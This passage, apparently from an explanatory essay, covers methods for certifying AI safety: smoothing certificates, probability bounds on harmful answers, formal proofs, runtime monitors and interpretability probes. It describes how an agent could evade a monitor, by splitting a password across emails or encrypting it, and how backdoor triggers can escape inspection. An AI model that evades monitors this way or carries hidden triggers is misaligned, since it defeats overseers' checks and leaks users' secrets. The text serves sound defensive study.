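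The guarantee lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues counted the images that the vote classified correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size.

| Radius | Correct and certified | Correct, with or without a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The last column also shows why a certificate is not enough by itself. The certificate guarantees that the label stays the same, but not that the label is correct.

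Harmful meaning in text has no comparable radius. Replacing "not" with "now" in "do not send the password" changes one letter and reverses the instruction, while a paraphrase can change every word without changing the request. A model also should not always respond alike to similarly worded messages. For example, it should help someone who wants to kill a frozen program and refuse someone who wants to kill a colleague.

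There is also no natural way to add a little noise to a word. Some researchers replaced random words with a blank marker, but *CluCERT* (2025) argues that this breaks grammar and meaning and that the certificates therefore fail against attacks that change the words but keep the meaning. *CluCERT* filters the text before calculating the radius, so that the certificate applies to the text's core content. The guarantee then depends on how well the filter separates that content from the rest. For models that read both images and text, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies only the image, and only against certain kinds of alteration.

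Other researchers fix the prompt and ask how likely the model is to give a harmful answer to it. The possible answers form a tree, with a branch for each next token, and the model assigns each branch a probability. If a search finds harmful answers with a total probability of 0.01% and harmless ones with a total of 99.5%, then the probability of a harmful answer is between 0.01% and 0.5%, whatever the unsearched branches contain. This is certain, provided that the search classified the answers correctly.

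*BEAVER* (2025) computes deterministic bounds of this type for single prompts. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal activity to steer the search towards harmful branches. Its main advance is an efficient lower bound that is useful even when the true probability of harm is extremely small. A lower bound proves that this probability is at least a certain value, but a developer needs an upper bound to certify safety.

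The deterministic bounds also apply to only one prompt at a time. To cover a range of prompts, *BEAVER* draws 300 at random for each task and reports the share that is risky with 95% or 99% confidence. If none of the 300 were risky, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1% on the risky share, and that limit would apply only to prompts from the same source.

### Machine-checked proof

A filter that blocks emails containing passwords from a list is simple enough to prove correct. This filter, called a *gate*, compares the text at each position of an outgoing email with every listed password and discards the email if it finds a match. An engineer can prove by induction that this works for emails of any length. Before the gate checks any position, it has missed no password. If it has checked the first k positions without a match, no listed password starts at any of them, and checking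 the next position without a match extends this to the first k + 1. If the gate reaches the end without a match, no listed password starts anywhere in the email.

The engineer has covered infinitely many emails without sending one. Proofs about real programs run to thousands of such steps, so people write them in a formal language and use a program called a *proof checker* to verify every step. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this work suits language models unusually well. If a model invents nonsense, the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker itself is small enough for people to verify. He expected AI to make formal verification far cheaper and therefore common.

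A proof covers only the statement proved. Suppose a proof shows that a program for opening attachments cannot crash with a memory error on any file of exactly 1,000 bytes. It does not cover longer files or other kinds of errors. It still covers far more than testing could, because there are about 10<sup>2,408</sup> files of that length.

All of this concerns ordinary code, and nobody has a comparable proof about what a large language model will do. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used program for testing software, likes formal verification but argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that many papers claim too much for it. One obstacle, according to him, is that even a small model has a few billion parameters, vastly more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the rounded numbers inside a computer as exact would simplify the proof, but he considers the conclusions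 irrelevant because rounding causes real faults.

His second reason would apply even with much better tools. A proof needs a precise statement of what to prove, and there is none for "does no harm". Supporters of a programme called "guaranteed safe AI" propose adding a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this does not solve the problem, because someone would still have to show that the model is accurate. His example is a proposal to require proof that whatever DNA synthesis machines make is safe for people. Biologists do not know what much of human DNA and RNA does, so nobody could write the required model.

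Defenders of formal methods answer that useful proposals can be much narrower. A synthesis machine could come with a proof that it never makes any sequence on a list of known pathogens, or a computer with a proof that nobody can log in without the right credentials. Proving these claims about code and lists does not require a model of the human body. The proofs also guarantee less, because the machine could still make a new pathogen that is not on the list.

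The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the use of AI to write verified software, but objects to treating it as a substitute for research on the safety of AI itself. Making proofs about software easier to produce would not resolve his objections about models. For the office agent, the practical course is to move as many rules as possible into code like the gate. If every email has to pass through the gate, a proof about the gate holds whatever the model writes, but it does not cover a polite email that persuades a supplier to pay the wrong account.

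### Monitors that block forbidden actions

The gate is a simple *monitor*, a program that watches a system run and can stop it. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider proved that if a monitor sees only the run so far and can only halt the system, every rule it can enforce is a safety property.

The reason is the same one that lets a single log refute a safety property. When a monitor halts a run, it has observed only a prefix, and it would halt every other run with that prefix too. To stop all the bad runs and none of the good ones, it must halt each bad run at a prefix that already guarantees a violation. Every violation of a safety property has such a prefix, but no violation of a liveness property does, since any prefix could still lead to success. If a monitor halts the agent because it has not yet reported the dead fire alarm, the halt itself ensures that the agent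 never reports it.

Unlike a tester, who can read the log after a violation, a monitor has to check each action before it takes effect and block any that would complete a violation. By definition, nothing that happens after a violation can undo it. A monitor that reads outgoing mail one second after the server sends it can raise an alarm, but any password in the mail has already leaked.

This can require memory. If the agent sends a 12-character password in three emails of four characters each, no single email contains it. The monitor has to store the first two pieces and block the third. It also has to recognise the pieces, which is easy if they are in plain text but may be impossible if the agent has encrypted them.

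A monitor that can only halt the system still cannot enforce some safety properties. "Report every fault within 60 seconds" is a safety property, but halting the system doesn't prevent a violation, because the deadline passes anyway. The monitor could file the report itself, but then it would be doing more than halting the system. It also cannot enforce rules that compare runs, because a monitor that watches one run cannot tell whether the agent would have behaved differently in a test.

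A monitor can support a guarantee without assumptions about the model's size, training or motives if every relevant action must pass through it, it can classify each action correctly, and the agent cannot disable it. These conditions can hold for current models when the rule concerns something that code can check, such as which network addresses an agent may contact. In Anthropic's four incidents of 2026, a working barrier would have kept the models off outsiders' machines whatever they inferred about their surroundings. But a misconfiguration caused those incidents, and another could disable the barrier, so someone has to check the barrier too.

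When the rule concerns meaning, the second condition fails. A program cannot compare an answer with a complete list of dangerous advice, so developers use another model as the monitor, and that model makes mistakes. *C-SafeGen* (2026) checks each claim as the answer is generated and gives an upper bound on the remaining risk of unsafe output. The bound holds with a chosen probability.

*C-SafeGen* can also certify a set of configurations by dividing the permitted chance of error among them. For example, if the total is 5% and there are 20 configurations, each might get 0.25%. This limits the chance that a developer who tries many configurations will find one that passes by luck. The bound is still a rate claim, and methods of this type generally assume that the examples used to calculate it resemble those in real use.

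### Evidence from inside the model

Agents A and B would produce the same record in every test that omits the message u, so the results of those tests cannot change the odds that the agent is B rather than A. But their weights differ, and inspecting them might reveal the difference. Suppose an inspection clears 95% of models like A and, by mistake, 40% of models like B. If the odds that the agent is B were 1 to 100 before the inspection, a clean result would lower them to about 1 to 240.

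*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of the computations inside a neural network. By mid-2024, researchers could extract *features* from models with billions of parameters. Features are patterns of internal activity that seem to stand for particular concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warns that this gap may widen as models grow.

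A probe can find information inside a model without showing whether the model uses it. For example, it may detect from an agent's internal activity that a message comes from outside the company, even though this information has no effect on whether the agent sends a password. To check for an effect, researchers alter that activity and observe whether the behaviour changes. If the agent stops leaking passwords when they switch off one component, they have evidence that the component helps cause the leak.

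Researchers can run this experiment only on particular messages. Suppose a component seems to control leaks, and they switch it off and see no leaks in 1,000 runs of the agent. The rule of three then puts the leak rate below 0.3% for messages like those in the experiment. But a message in Polish might still cause a leak through some other component. Dijkstra could reason from a multiplier's structure to all 2<sup>54</sup> multiplications because the wiring and the rules of arithmetic together determine every result. Nobody has a description of a large language model that is both complete and simple enough for such an argument. Srivastava's guarantee for testers with internal access is therefore stated as a number of samples.

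The 40% in the example has the same weakness. Researchers can measure how often an inspection misses a trigger only on models whose triggers they know about, usually because they planted them. Accidental triggers may look different inside the model, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some planted ones can escape any efficient inspection, even of the complete weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* itself doubts whether current methods are sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss, and lists false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks.

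Internal evidence has one practical advantage over tests before release. A company can run a probe on every message its agent handles, so it does not have to guess in advance which messages will arrive. However, the probe will raise an alarm on u only if the agent's internal activity resembles the activity in the probe's training examples.
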